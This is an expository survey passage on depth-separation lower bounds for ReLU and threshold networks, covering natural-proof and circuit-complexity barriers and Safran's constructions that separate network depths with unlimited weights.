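The two exponential bounds for IP are examples. They use little more than the small spectral norm of its ±1 matrix, and small MAJ∘THR and THR∘MAJ circuits cannot compute any function whose matrix has a spectral norm of at most 3·2^(d/2). Nearly all functions meet this condition, because a random ±1 matrix has a norm of about 2·2^(d/2). Computing the norm takes time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

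A natural proof also gives an attack on cryptography. A pseudorandom function family is a collection of functions, each easy to compute with its secret key. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish a random member of the family from a truly random function. Suppose the proof gives lower bounds for a circuit type whose small circuits can compute every member. Then no member has the property, by usefulness, but a truly random function has it with noticeable probability, by largeness. Checking the property therefore breaks the family. The check takes time 2^(O(n)), so the argument needs a family that withstands attacks this long, which is a reasonable assumption if the key is much longer than n.

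If a class of circuits can compute secure pseudorandom functions, no natural proof gives a superpolynomial lower bound against that class. Natural proofs work against constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. *Separating Circuits* (2021) explains that these circuits cannot compute pseudorandom functions, because a test running in time 2^(polylog(n)) distinguishes every function they compute from random functions.

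The barrier for threshold circuits starts at depth 4 because that is the smallest depth with a known candidate family of pseudorandom functions. Naor and Reingold, and Krause and Lucks, constructed such candidates with polynomial size and weights. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems such as factoring and discrete logarithms. A candidate at depth 3 would extend the barrier to that depth, while a fast enough attack on the depth-4 candidates would remove the current grounds for the barrier at depth 4.

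The barrier limits which proof methods can work, but the lower bounds may still be true. *Separating Circuits* names Ryan Williams's algorithmic method as a way around the barrier, because it does not produce a property that many functions share. However, this method has not yet given superpolynomial lower bounds for THR∘THR.

### Barriers for well-behaved targets

Vardi and Shamir's reduction compares two constant depths. Vardi and colleagues (2021) also cover targets that need networks whose depth grows with d, provided that the target is "benign". A function from [0, 1]^d to [0, 1] is benign if it has a polynomial Lipschitz constant and an exponential-time algorithm can compute O(log d) correct bits of its value from O(log d) bits of each coordinate.

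Suppose that polynomial-size networks of some depth k ≥ 4 cannot approximate a benign function under a distribution in which each coordinate has polynomially bounded density. Vardi and colleagues prove that some Boolean function computable in exponential time then has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth k − 2. Even for k = 4, where the circuits have depth 2, this would solve an open problem, because nobody has ruled out that polynomial-size THR∘THR circuits can compute every function computable in exponential time. If the benign function is computable in polynomial time, the hard Boolean function is in P.

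The proof is shorter than the one for arbitrary targets. Because the target f is not steep, rounding its inputs changes its value only slightly. The algorithm for f then defines a Boolean function from the rounded input bits to the output bits. If a circuit of depth k − 2 computed that function, the same input and output conversions would turn it into a depth-k network for f. The argument doesn't use a deeper network, so it applies to lower bounds alone as well as to separations.

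Both parts of the definition are necessary.

- Without the Lipschitz condition, Matus Telgarsky's 2016 sawtooth function is a counterexample. It depends on a single coordinate and consists of 2^(d−1) identical triangles. A network of depth d and constant width computes it, while no constant-depth network of polynomial width can approximate it. Its Lipschitz constant is 2^d.
- Without the condition on computing time, a counting argument gives a 1-Lipschitz function that no polynomial-size network with weights of polynomially many bits can approximate. There are simply more such functions, even up to small errors, than there are networks. The function may be impossible to compute in exponential time. The required error here is an inverse polynomial, so this agrees with the result of Hsu and colleagues that constant error is easy under the uniform distribution.

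Vardi and colleagues also found barriers to proving lower bounds on the total number of neurons, whatever the depth. If polynomial-size networks cannot approximate some function computable in exponential time, then some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits of any kind. This holds even for target functions with exponential Lipschitz constants, provided the exponential-time algorithm can handle polynomially many bits per coordinate.

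Even much smaller lower bounds can settle open problems. If networks with O(d log² d) neurons cannot approximate some benign, polynomial-time computable function to some inverse polynomial error, then some function in P has no threshold circuits of linear size. Whether P contains such a function is also open.

They prove a lower bound within a factor of log³ d of this limit. They construct a benign function, computable in polynomial time, that networks with O(d) neurons can approximate but networks with o(d/log d) neurons cannot. The proof extends their communication bound for IP to networks with an average squared error of 1/400 on random bits. It uses the same four-term identity as the later self-reduction of Safran and colleagues. Two players evaluate the network on the four randomised pairs and add the answers modulo 2, which they can do because a communication protocol has no limit on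 depth.

### Exact real outputs and yes/no outputs

The barriers concern approximation to within an inverse polynomial, so a theorem about exact computation can avoid them. For example, Krishnan and Mossel show that a network of width w and depth k that exactly computes the product of square roots of primes on n input bits must satisfy w^k = Ω(2^n). With n = 1,000 and a width of one million, the depth must be at least about 50.

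A network with only a few neurons per layer can compute the product at depth n + 1. Each layer handles one bit x and its prime p. If a is the product so far and M is a large constant, the layer computes

max{a − Mx, 0} + max{√p·a − M(1 − x), 0}.

This equals a when x = 0 and √p·a when x = 1.

The lower bound comes from counting paths through the network. On a fixed input, each ReLU either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs 0. The network's output is therefore a sum over paths from the inputs to the output, where each path contributes either 0 or the product of the weights along it. There are O(w^k) paths, so every output is the sum of a subset of the same O(w^k) real numbers.

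For two bits with primes 2 and 3, the products are 1, √2, √3 and √6. No rational combination of these four numbers is zero unless all its coefficients are zero. The same holds for the 2^n products in general, by a 1940 theorem of Besicovitch. Rational combinations of fewer than 2^n numbers cannot produce 2^n independent ones, so w^k must be at least of order 2^n. This argument does not depend on the size of the weights.

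The natural-proofs barrier doesn't apply because independence over the rationals is a property of exact real numbers and cannot be determined from a truth table. But the bound also no longer holds once the outputs are rounded. Safran adds that the theorem does not separate any two fixed depths. At depth n, one less than the depth of the efficient network, its lower bound on width is only a constant.

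Krishnan and Mossel prove that a similar theorem for yes/no outputs would give new circuit bounds. Here a ReLU network answers yes if its output exceeds 1/2. If no ReLU networks of depth s(n) with polynomial width and weights of polynomially many bits compute an explicit family of Boolean functions, then no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth proportional to s(n) compute it either. If s(n) grows with n, however slowly, the family lies outside TC0, the class of functions with constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits. Proving that an explicit family lies outside TC0 is a central open problem.

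Their proof replaces each gate with two ReLU neurons and allows two network layers for each layer of gates, but the conversion of Vardi and Shamir needs only one. If the inputs are already bits, the layer that rounds them is also unnecessary, and if the network's output is compared with 1/2, that comparison can replace the last gate. The barriers therefore start at smaller depths for such networks.

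| Inputs | What the network must produce | Ruling out depth-k networks rules out circuits of depth |
|---|---|---|
| real numbers | a number with small average error | k − 2 |
| bits | a number with small average error | k − 1 |
| bits | a yes/no answer after comparison with 1/2 | k |

A superpolynomial size lower bound for depth-2 networks with yes/no outputs and unlimited weights would also be a lower bound for THR∘THR. For approximation on bits, the same problem appears at depth 3. A depth-3 bound can avoid it only if the inputs are not bits.

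Krishnan and Mossel suggest that a future theorem about approximation replace exact independence with a measurable gap. It would show that the list of outputs of some explicit function stays a certain distance away from everything a small network can produce. The product of square roots cannot be that function, because its leading digits are too easy to compute. Their barrier implies that finding a function that works is as hard as proving a new circuit bound.

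### A checklist, and the depth-2 theorem

The table lists what to check for a planned superpolynomial lower bound on real inputs, with the 2024 theorem of Safran and colleagues in the last column.

| Feature | When the barriers apply | 2024 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the networks ruled out | 4 or more | 2 |
| Depth of the network that succeeds | constant; for benign targets, any depth | 3 |
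| Support radius | polynomial, up to rare exceptions | 1 |
| Conditional density | polynomial, up to rare exceptions | about 12√d |
| Lipschitz constant | polynomial, for the benign barriers only | about 4.5 |
| Squared error that is hard to reach | constant or inverse polynomial | 1/400 |
| Output | a real number, approximately right | the same |
| Weights of the networks ruled out | unlimited; if polynomial, the barriers start at depth 5 | limited |

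The radius and the density have to be checked together, because shrinking all inputs by a factor of L divides the radius by L but multiplies the conditional densities by L. Rescaling therefore cannot get around the assumptions. Safran's 2026 hierarchy for deeper networks avoids the barrier because all its inputs lie at exponential distance from the origin. Shrinking those inputs to fit the unit ball would make the densities exponentially large instead.

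The distribution in the 2024 theorem is regular in this sense even though it consists of exponentially many tiny clusters. Any line parallel to a coordinate axis that meets one of the tiny cubes crosses it for a length of 1/(12√d). The distribution is uniform on the cubes, so the conditional density is at most 12√d, or 120 for d = 100. (The small rescaling that fits the support into the ball raises this to 126.)

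The theorem therefore satisfies the assumptions about the target, the distribution and the error. It still meets no barrier, because it rules out only depth-2 networks, and a lower bound for networks with so few layers doesn't require solving an open circuit problem. Safran and colleagues give the same reason and say that, to the best of their knowledge, their result settles no open problem in circuit complexity.

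The same statement with depths 4 and 5 in place of 2 and 3, and with unlimited weights, would solve the THR∘THR problem. As far as these reductions show, removing the weight limit at depth 2 would not solve it. But extending the existing proof to unlimited weights at depth 2 would require first solving the THR∘THR problem for IP, because the proof ends by converting the network into a depth-2 threshold circuit, whose weights would then also be unlimited.

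## Lower bounds without a limit on the weights, and for deeper networks

The lower bound for the smooth target on the unit ball applies only when no weight of the depth-2 network exceeds a limit C. Eldan and Shamir's bound holds for weights of any size, but their input distribution extends over all of space. In August 2026, Safran proved a bound that holds for weights of any size on a bounded set of inputs, and extended it from depth 2 to every depth. However, all the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin.

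### Where the weight limit enters

In the 2024 proof by Safran and colleagues, C affects every step. The table gives its effect for ReLU networks of width w.

| Step | Effect of C |
|---|---|
| Fixing the offset in the tiny cubes | biases grow in proportion to C, which is harmless |
| Removing the random labels | the squared error can reach order w²C⁴d², and the sampling estimate fails when C approaches 2^(d/12) |
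| Averaging randomised copies | the number of copies grows like C⁴ |
| Replacing neurons by staircases | the number of steps per neuron grows like C² |
| Applying the circuit bound for IP | the bound is 2^(d/3) divided by the output weights |

The correlation argument avoids most of these steps but still needs a limit on the output weights, because huge ones could magnify the neurons' tiny correlations with IP.

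For sigmoid and threshold neurons, only the output weights affect the lower bound. For ReLU neurons, the product of the two layers' weights affects it, because a network can shrink one layer's weights and enlarge the other's without changing its output. With two-part labels, d = 100 and a squared error of 1/400, the lower bound is about 2.4 × 10¹³/C² ReLU neurons. Once C exceeds about 280,000, the bound is below 300, the size of the depth-3 network that computes the target.

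### What the circuit route would need

Suppose we drop the limit but still reduce the problem to bits. A ReLU neuron on n bits, with weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, then equals a weighted sum of n + 1 threshold gates:

max{z, 0} = w₁·[x₁ = 1 and z ≥ 0] + … + wₙ·[xₙ = 1 and z ≥ 0] + b·[z ≥ 0],

where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each bracket is a single threshold gate, because for a large enough M, the condition "xᵢ = 1 and z ≥ 0" is the same as z + M·xᵢ ≥ M. For example, max{3x₁ − 2x₂, 0} at x = 11 is 3 − 2 = 1. This conversion is exact for weights of any size, so it needs no staircase.

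A network with m ReLU neurons is therefore a weighted sum of at most m(n + 1) threshold gates. If it approximates IP with average squared error 1/400, its output differs from IP by 1/2 or more on at most 1% of inputs. Thresholding the output gives a THR∘THR circuit that computes IP on 99% of inputs. So the circuit route needs an exponential lower bound for THR∘THR circuits that compute IP on 99% of inputs. The best known lower bound for IP is linear, even for circuits that make no mistakes.

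*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* notes that average-case circuit bounds are useful for this kind of approximation. Kane and Williams proved such a bound for Andreev's function. Their bound implies that a depth-2 ReLU network with weights of any size needs on the order of √n/log³ n neurons to approximate that function with squared error 1/400. With threshold neurons, the bound is n^1.5/log³ n.

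A much larger bound on bits would solve an open circuit problem. For an integer L, the expression

max{L + 1, 0} − 2·max{L, 0} + max{L − 1, 0}

is 1 if L = 0 and 0 otherwise, so three ReLU neurons compute an exact threshold gate. If small ReLU networks with unlimited weights cannot approximate some explicit Boolean function, then small weighted sums of exact threshold gates cannot compute it either. According to *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025), proving superpolynomial lower bounds for such sums has been a major open problem for decades.

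Sigmoid neurons have no comparable exact conversion. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* notes that it is unclear whether Boolean circuits of polynomial size and any depth can simulate sigmoid circuits with unlimited weights and no required margin. A lower bound for THR∘THR might therefore not imply one for sigmoid circuits.

These obstacles come from reducing the problem to bits. The 2024 target is constant on each tiny cube, and the first step of the proof discards the continuous part of the input. A target that varies within each cube allows a different argument.

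### Cutting off the heavy tail

One could also start from Eldan and Shamir's theorem, which allows unlimited weights, and discard all inputs beyond some large radius. Under their distribution with d = 100, only about 0.2% of inputs are more than 1,000 from the origin, and the target is zero on those inputs.

This does not work because a network's error may lie entirely in the part we discard. Far from the origin, a depth-2 ReLU network is either bounded or grows linearly over a cone of directions. If it grows linearly, its squared error at distance r grows like r², while the probability density of the distance falls only like 1/r². The average squared error is therefore infinite, even if the network matches the target almost perfectly within radius 1,000. The original theorem holds trivially for such a network and gives no information about its error on the inputs we keep.

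Truncation works for networks with bounded outputs. If a network's output never exceeds H in absolute value, then for d = 100 the inputs beyond a large radius R contribute at most about 2(H + 2)²/R to the error. A sigmoid network with m neurons has H ≤ mC, up to a constant at the output, so a large enough R makes this contribution negligible. But R then depends on C, so the argument again requires a limit on the weights.

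In 2019, Safran and colleagues called it a major open problem to separate depth 3 from depth 2 on a bounded domain without any limit on the weights. The case k = 2 of Safran's theorem solves this problem as they stated it.

### Depth 2: a roof in every cube

Safran's proof starts with a function that no affine function approximates well, where an affine function is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. On the cube (−1, 1)^d, let

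h₀(u) = 1 − |u₁|.

Its graph is shaped like a roof with its ridge at u₁ = 0. For uniformly random inputs, the best affine approximation is the constant 1/2, with mean squared error 1/12.

The construction places a tiny copy of this cube, with its roof, near each of the 2^d corners (±1/2, …, ±1/2). Each input is a uniformly random point in a randomly chosen tiny cube.

The neuron max{⟨w, x⟩ + b, 0} is affine on each side of the hyperplane ⟨w, x⟩ + b = 0, so it is affine on any tiny cube that the hyperplane misses. If the hyperplanes of all the neurons miss a tiny cube, the whole network is affine on that cube, so its average squared error there is at least 1/12.

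The tiny cubes are small enough, and their positions irregular enough, that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. The hyperplanes of w neurons therefore meet at most wd of the 2^d cubes, and the total error is at least

(1/12)·(1 − wd/2^d).

This is at least 1/24 for every width up to 2^d/(2d). For d = 100, the network needs more than 6 × 10²⁷ neurons to get below 1/24.

The argument holds for weights of any size. Multiplying w and b by a million does not move the hyperplane, and no affine function, however steep, approximates a roof with error below 1/2. But the argument does depend on the activation. A sigmoid neuron is curved on both sides of its hyperplane, so it is not exactly affine on the cubes that the hyperplane misses.

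### Moving the cubes off the corners

If the tiny cubes sat exactly at the corners, the ridges of all the roofs would lie on the two hyperplanes x₁ = 1/2 and x₁ = −1/2, and six ReLU neurons that depend only on x₁ could compute the target. We therefore have to shift the cubes so that no hyperplane passes through many of them. But a depth-3 network of polynomial width must be able to undo the shifts, so they cannot come from a random table with 2^d entries.

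Safran computes the shifts from parities.

1. Choose M sets of coordinates, with M of order d³. For each corner and each set, record +1 if the corner has an even number of negative coordinates in the set, and −1 if it has an odd number. Every corner then has a list of M signs. For suitable sets, the lists of different corners are nearly perpendicular, so any d + 1 lists are linearly independent.

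2. Multiply each list by a fixed d × M matrix B with very small entries. The result is the shift for that corner, which changes each coordinate by at most 1/(64d).

3. Choose B so that no d + 1 shifted centres lie on one hyperplane. For each group of d + 1 corners, a certain determinant is zero exactly when their centres lie on a common hyperplane. This determinant is a polynomial in the entries of B, and it is not zero for every B. The product of these polynomials over all groups has degree below 2^(d(d+2)). A nonzero polynomial cannot vanish on a whole grid that has more values per entry than its degree, so a fine enough grid contains a suitable B.

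One hidden layer can compute all the shifts. Each parity is a zigzag function of a sum of coordinates, so it takes 2d ReLU neurons, and the M parities together take O(d⁴). The zigzag is flat around the relevant values, so the shift is constant across each tiny cube.

A hyperplane can still meet d + 1 cubes whose centres don't lie on a common hyperplane, because the cubes have some width. The entries of B are fractions with denominators of 2^(O(d²)), so each nonzero determinant is at least 2^(−O(d³)) in absolute value. If a hyperplane met d + 1 cubes, moving their centres onto it would reduce this determinant to zero. When the cubes have half-side r = 2^(−O(d³)), moving the centres within them changes the determinant too little for this to happen. With the constants in the proof, r is about 2^(−1,024,000) for d = 100.

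The first hidden layer of the depth-3 network computes the shift Δ(x) and the nearest corner τ(x). Subtracting both from the input and magnifying the result gives

S(x) = (x − Δ(x) − τ(x))/r,

which is exactly the position u within the original large cube. Three neurons in the second hidden layer then compute the roof. For d = 100, about 5.6 million parities are enough, so the first layer has about 1.1 billion neurons. This is a large network, but a depth-2 network needs more than 10¹⁸ times as many neurons.

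### Removing one layer at a time

To get a target that is hard at depth 3, Safran puts a copy of the whole depth-2 construction into each tiny cube. Each of the 2^d outer cubes then contains 2^d inner cubes, and each inner cube has a roof. The new target is the old one applied to S(x). Computing S takes only one more hidden layer, of O(d⁴) neurons, because its final subtraction and magnification merge into the weights of the next layer.

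In a depth-3 network of width 2^d/(4d), the hyperplanes of the first hidden layer meet at most a quarter of the outer cubes. On each of the other outer cubes, the first layer is affine, so we can absorb it into the weights of the second. This leaves a depth-2 network of the same width, which must approximate a copy of the depth-2 target on that cube. The hyperplanes of this depth-2 network meet at most a quarter of the inner cubes there. The depth-3 network is therefore affine on at least 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of all the inner cubes, and its error is at least 9/16 × 1/12 ≈ 0.047, which is above 1/24.

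Every further copying step adds one hidden layer to the network that computes the target, and the proof removes one more from the network that tries to approximate it. After k − 1 steps, a depth-k network of width w has an average squared error of at least

(1/12)·(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

After a final rescaling of the inputs, this gives the theorem. For every k ≥ 2 and d ≥ 2, there are an input distribution and a target with Lipschitz constant 1 and values in [0, 1] such that:

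- a depth-(k + 1) ReLU network of width O(d⁴) computes the target exactly;
- every depth-k ReLU network of width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)), with any weights, has an average squared error of at least 1/24.

For d = 100 and k = 10, the second statement covers widths up to 7 × 10²⁶.

No one had previously proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower network has depth 3 or more. Telgarsky's sawtooth separates a fixed depth only from a growing one. No function of a single variable can separate two fixed depths exponentially, because a one-variable function computed by a ReLU network of fixed depth and polynomial width has only polynomially many linear pieces, so one hidden layer can reproduce it with about one neuron per piece. Safran's target function avoids this limit by spreading its roofs over d dimensions.

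### The exponential scale

Before the final rescaling, all inputs lie in the cube (−1, 1)^d, but the target is extremely steep because each copying step can multiply its Lipschitz constant by up to 4/r. To bring the constant down to 1, Safran stretches the inputs by a factor of (4/r)^(k−1). The smallest cubes then have side 2·4^(k−1), which is 8 for k = 2. They all lie at distance 2^(Θ((k−1)d³)) from the origin, where Θ means up to constant factors in both directions. For d = 100 and k = 2, this distance is roughly 10^(308,000). Shrinking the inputs to fit the unit ball would make the target steeper by the same factor.

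Without this scale, the theorem would solve open circuit problems for k ≥ 4. It meets all of Vardi and Shamir's conditions except the one on the support. The target's values lie in [0, 1], and the density of each coordinate given the others is at most 1/8, but no box of polynomial size contains any of the inputs when d is large.

That condition limits the size of the hidden layer that converts real coordinates to bits. On a grid with spacing 1/p, the last bit of a coordinate between −R and R switches about 2Rp times, and a single hidden layer needs about one neuron per switch. If R is polynomial, so is the size of this layer. At the distances in Safran's construction, the layer would need exponentially many neurons, so a target that is hard for networks no longer yields a function that is hard for circuits.

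### Exact computation on an ordinary cube

Safran also proves a separation of depth 4 from depth 3 without an exponential scale, but only for exact computation. The target function maps the cube (−1, 1)^d to [0, 1] and has Lipschitz constant at most 2√d. A depth-4 network computes it with hidden layers of O(d⁴), 2d and 1 neurons. Any depth-3 network that agrees with it on the whole cube, whatever its weights, needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in its first hidden layer, which is about 6 × 10²⁷ for d = 100.

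The construction starts with the pyramid

t(x) = max{1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|, 0}.

The 2^(d−1) points whose last coordinate is 0 and whose other coordinates are all ±1/(d − 1) lie on the edge of the pyramid's base. On a suitable plane through each of these points, the pyramid looks like max{a − |b|, 0}, where a and b are coordinates on the plane. This function has three creases, which start at the point and run along b = 0, b = a and b = −a for a > 0.

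A depth-2 ReLU network cannot reproduce this pattern. Each of its neurons creates a crease along a whole line, with the same change of slope everywhere on it, so a crease cannot stop at a point. So no depth-2 network matches the pyramid in any neighbourhood of any of these points, however small.

Suppose a depth-3 network matches the pyramid, but none of its first-layer neurons switches at one of the points. Near that point the first layer is affine, so we can absorb it into the second, which leaves a depth-2 network that matches the pyramid there. This is impossible, so each point must have at least one first-layer neuron that switches there.

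For the plain pyramid, the single hyperplane x_d = 0 passes through all the points, and a small depth-3 network computes the function. Safran therefore shifts the points with the same parity-based map as before, keeping the function's shape around each point. After the shift, no hyperplane contains more than d of the points, so at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons must switch. Exponentially small cubes are unnecessary because single points have no width.

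The hardness disappears if we allow a small error. The shifts add up to at most 1/(32(d − 1)) over all coordinates, so the new target differs from the plain pyramid by at most that much at every input. For d = 100, a depth-3 network with 201 neurons that computes the plain pyramid is within 0.0004 of the target everywhere.

Two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of up to ten numbers exactly, but nobody knows whether they are enough for eleven or more. It is also open whether depth-3 ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function exactly. The theorem shows that even if they can, some functions with small depth-4 networks require exponential width at depth 3.

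### The missing combination

The table compares the four results.

| | Eldan and Shamir, 2016 | Safran and colleagues, 2024 | Safran, 2026, average error | Safran, 2026, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depths separated | 3 from 2 | 3 from 2 | k + 1 from k | 4 from 3 |
| Weights of the shallower network | unlimited | below a small exponential in d | unlimited | unlimited |
| Support of the inputs | all of space, heavy tail | unit ball | bounded, at distance 2^(Θ((k−1)d³)) | cube of radius √d |
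| Lipschitz constant | order d² | about 4.5 | 1 | at most 2√d |
| Squared error that is hard to reach | a constant | 1/400 | 1/24 | only 0 |
| Activation | almost any | almost any | ReLU | ReLU |

No result combines unlimited weights, a constant error, a constant Lipschitz constant and a support of constant radius. None exists even if the radius and the Lipschitz constant may grow polynomially with d. The known circuit barriers do not obstruct such a result when the shallower network has depth 2 or 3.

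Counting the cubes that hyperplanes miss cannot give this combination, wherever we place the cubes. Suppose the cubes have side 2r and lie within distance R of the origin. Then about R/r parallel hyperplanes, spaced 2r apart, meet every cube, so the counting argument cannot prove a width lower bound larger than about R/r. The target must also differ from every affine function by a constant amount within a cube of diagonal 2r√d, so its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order 1/(r√d). The width bound is therefore at most of order RL√d, and it can be exponential in d only if R·L is too. A network whose hyperplanes meet every cube may still approximate the target badly, but proving that would require a bound on its error inside the cubes that the hyperplanes cross.
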